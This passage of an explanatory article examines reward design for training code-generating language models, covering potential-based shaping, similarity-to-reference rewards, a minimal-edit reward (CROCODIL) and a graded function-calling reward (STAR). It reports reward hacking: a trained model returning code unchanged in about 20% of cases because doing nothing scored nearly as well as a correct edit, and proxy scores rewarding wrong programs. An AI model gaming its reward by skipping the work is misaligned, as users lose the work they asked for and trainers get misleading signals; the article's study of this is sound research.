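$$U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can't affect which attempt is best, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on what the policy did. In an example by Grześ, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Once $\gamma$ is above about 0.1, the state with no reward scores higher. To keep the guarantee, the potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends.

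For a program, the state is the prompt plus the code written so far. Suppose the potential is similarity to the reference, with no discounting. As the policy writes the version with the reversed sign, the potential might rise from 0 to 0.50 and then to 0.96. Proper shaping adds 0.50 and 0.46 to the reward along the way, then subtracts 0.96 when the program ends. For `max(a, b)`, it adds 0.55 and subtracts 0.55. The shaping rewards sum to zero for both programs, so only the test results determine which one gets the higher reward.

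A similarity bonus given once at the end leaves out that final deduction, so the wrong program keeps its 0.96 and the correct one its 0.55. This difference is the term that Grześ requires to be zero. Enough weight on reliable tests can still prevent the bonus from changing which policy is best, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

Rewarding similarity in the proper form would be safe but not very useful with ordinary GRPO, which gives each rollout a single total reward. The added rewards sum to the same amount for every program, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean reward. They can help only a method that assigns credit to individual steps. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes such a use for predictions of output length, where shaping redistributes the learning signal over the tokens without rewarding answers for being short.

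The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, not the one a training run reaches, and it assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems change their guidance during training, as would happen if a trainer updated a learned judge. Grześ notes that some guarantees extend to changing potentials under mild conditions.

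Klassen's slides suggest choosing a potential close to the best reward still achievable from each state. For half-written code, that is roughly the chance that the finished program will work. A good judge could estimate this chance, but similarity to one reference is a poor estimate of it when the policy has started on a different valid approach.

### Which tasks suit a similarity reward

Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers and recommend starting from the most reliable check that a task allows. Their advice on similarity depends on the task:

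| Task | Main reward | Use of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Tests | Extra signal when passes are rare |
| Resolving repository issues | Tests | Extra signal to reduce cost or stabilise training |
| Code search | Ranking quality | Minor extra signal |
| Completing code fragments | Comparison with the reference, or retrieval | Can be the main reward |
| Describing code in words | Similarity | Main reward |
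| Repairing security flaws without tests | Similarity | Main reward, with a learned judge if correct fixes look too different |

Masud and colleagues advise against combining signals in a weighted sum that lets a high proxy score make up for failed tests. They prefer using tests to gate, calibrate or filter the proxy. They also ask researchers to report how sensitive results are to the weights, how well the proxy's ranking agrees with actual correctness, and what each part of the reward adds to performance on the real task.

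This is sound advice, but they don't always follow it in their examples. They present PPOCoder as a way to keep tests primary, even though its reward is the kind of sum they advise against. They also call any helpful extra score "shaping", whether or not the theorem's guarantee applies.

### When closeness is part of the task

Sometimes a user does want the output to stay close to existing code. Someone who asks for a small change usually doesn't want the model to rename variables or restructure the function as well, because every extra change takes time to review. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained a model to make smaller edits. Their reward compares the new code with the code before the edit, not with a reference solution. It multiplies two scores:

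$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times (0.2b + 0.4p_{\text{old}} + 0.4p_{\text{new}})$$

$D_m$ measures the size of the model's edit by multiplying the number of characters changed plus one by the number of lines changed plus one. $D_h$ is the same measure for the developer's edit, which is used only to estimate how much change the task needs. In the second factor, $b$ is 1 if the code builds, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

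Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, a small model that tended to over-edit, on 355 Rust tasks. Its edits became roughly half as large. On code written by four other models, the share of edits that passed every test rose, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% on code by Qwen3.5. On code written by Olmo3, the share fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, a difference of only three tasks out of 79. Telling the untrained model to make minimal changes had no consistent effect.

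Some of the reduction came from not doing the task. The trained model returned the code unchanged in about 20% of cases and sometimes failed to carry a requested renaming through the function. The formula helps explain this. Unchanged code that still builds and passes its old tests earns about 0.6. A fully correct edit earns 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but 0.6, about the same as unchanged code, if it is twice as large by the same measure. Even so, on tasks that both the original and trained models solved, the trained model's edits were usually smaller, so it learned to avoid unnecessary changes.

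Comparison with a reference is also easier to defend for function calls. A model that uses outside tools has to name a function and fill in its arguments, such as a city and a number of days for a weather forecast. This leaves far less freedom than writing a program, and some arguments have only one right value. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used a graded similarity reward to train small models for this task. Numbers and true/false values must match the reference exactly, while text earns partial credit for words it shares with the reference in the same order.

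A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the graded reward scored 53.0% on ACEBench, a test of function calling, compared with 35.7% when trained with an all-or-nothing reward. The benefit was much smaller on another benchmark, BFCL, where the scores were 51.7% and 51.1%. The comparison doesn't show that rewarding similarity works better than running the calls and checking the results.

Ni and colleagues argue that a request often has several valid calls and that an all-or-nothing reward punishes the alternatives too harshly. Partial credit for matching text can still mislead. If the reference asks for a three-day forecast for "Paris", a call for "Paris, Texas" with the right number of days gets 0.83 for its arguments, while a call for the right city with the wrong number of days gets 0.5.
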